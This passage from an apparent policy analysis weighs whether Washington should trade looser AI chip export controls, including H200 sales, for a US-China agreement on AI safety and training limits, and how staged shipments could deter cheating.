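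Washington still has something to offer as long as Chinese labs want American chips. Mallaby told The Wire China in May 2026 that the two countries should make a deal on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, and that he would consider loosening the chip controls in exchange. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks that tightening the controls while publicly accusing China of theft makes technical talks harder. McGuire would pair narrow talks with tighter controls, so that the United States could write the rules it wanted and then press China to adopt them.

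*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Sheehan and Singer, 2026) rejects any trade of chips for safety. Singer attributes the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks to mismatched delegations, since the US sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. Sheehan argues that safety work done as a half-hearted concession will fail. This is convincing for safety research, which depends on people who want it to succeed, but less convincing for a limit on training, because inspectors can check compliance whatever Beijing's reasons for accepting the limit.

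The bigger problem is that the offer is losing value, as Beijing showed by refusing most H200s. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticized the Trump administration for getting little in return for approving the chip. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting relief. That made the AI talks easier to restart, since Beijing was no longer demanding chips first, but it left Washington with less to trade.

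Beijing still has some interest in US chips, since it has let a few companies buy H200s, apparently to train frontier models. A training limit would have to cover those chips, so a deal that sold them to China would also increase its ability to break the limit.

Selling a few at a time would reduce this danger. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment suggested using each shipment as leverage, as Washington has done in the Middle East. In the model above, future shipments are part of what a cheating government would lose. If they were worth 15 points to Beijing, they would raise L from 25 back to 40 and lower the required detection chance from 40 to 25 percent.

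Chips already in China give Washington no such leverage. McGuire estimates that a cutoff in sales would take a few years to have its effect, because the old chips keep working. Tang and Tran add that the conditions on H200 sales are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

Rented computing would give Washington faster leverage, since it could cut off a customer within hours. But China's push for self-sufficiency is meant to remove that kind of American control, so Beijing would be unlikely to let its best laboratories depend on rentals. For now Washington has little supply it could threaten to withhold, since Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China and the November rule restricts large rentals abroad. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the president could not offer stronger chips either.
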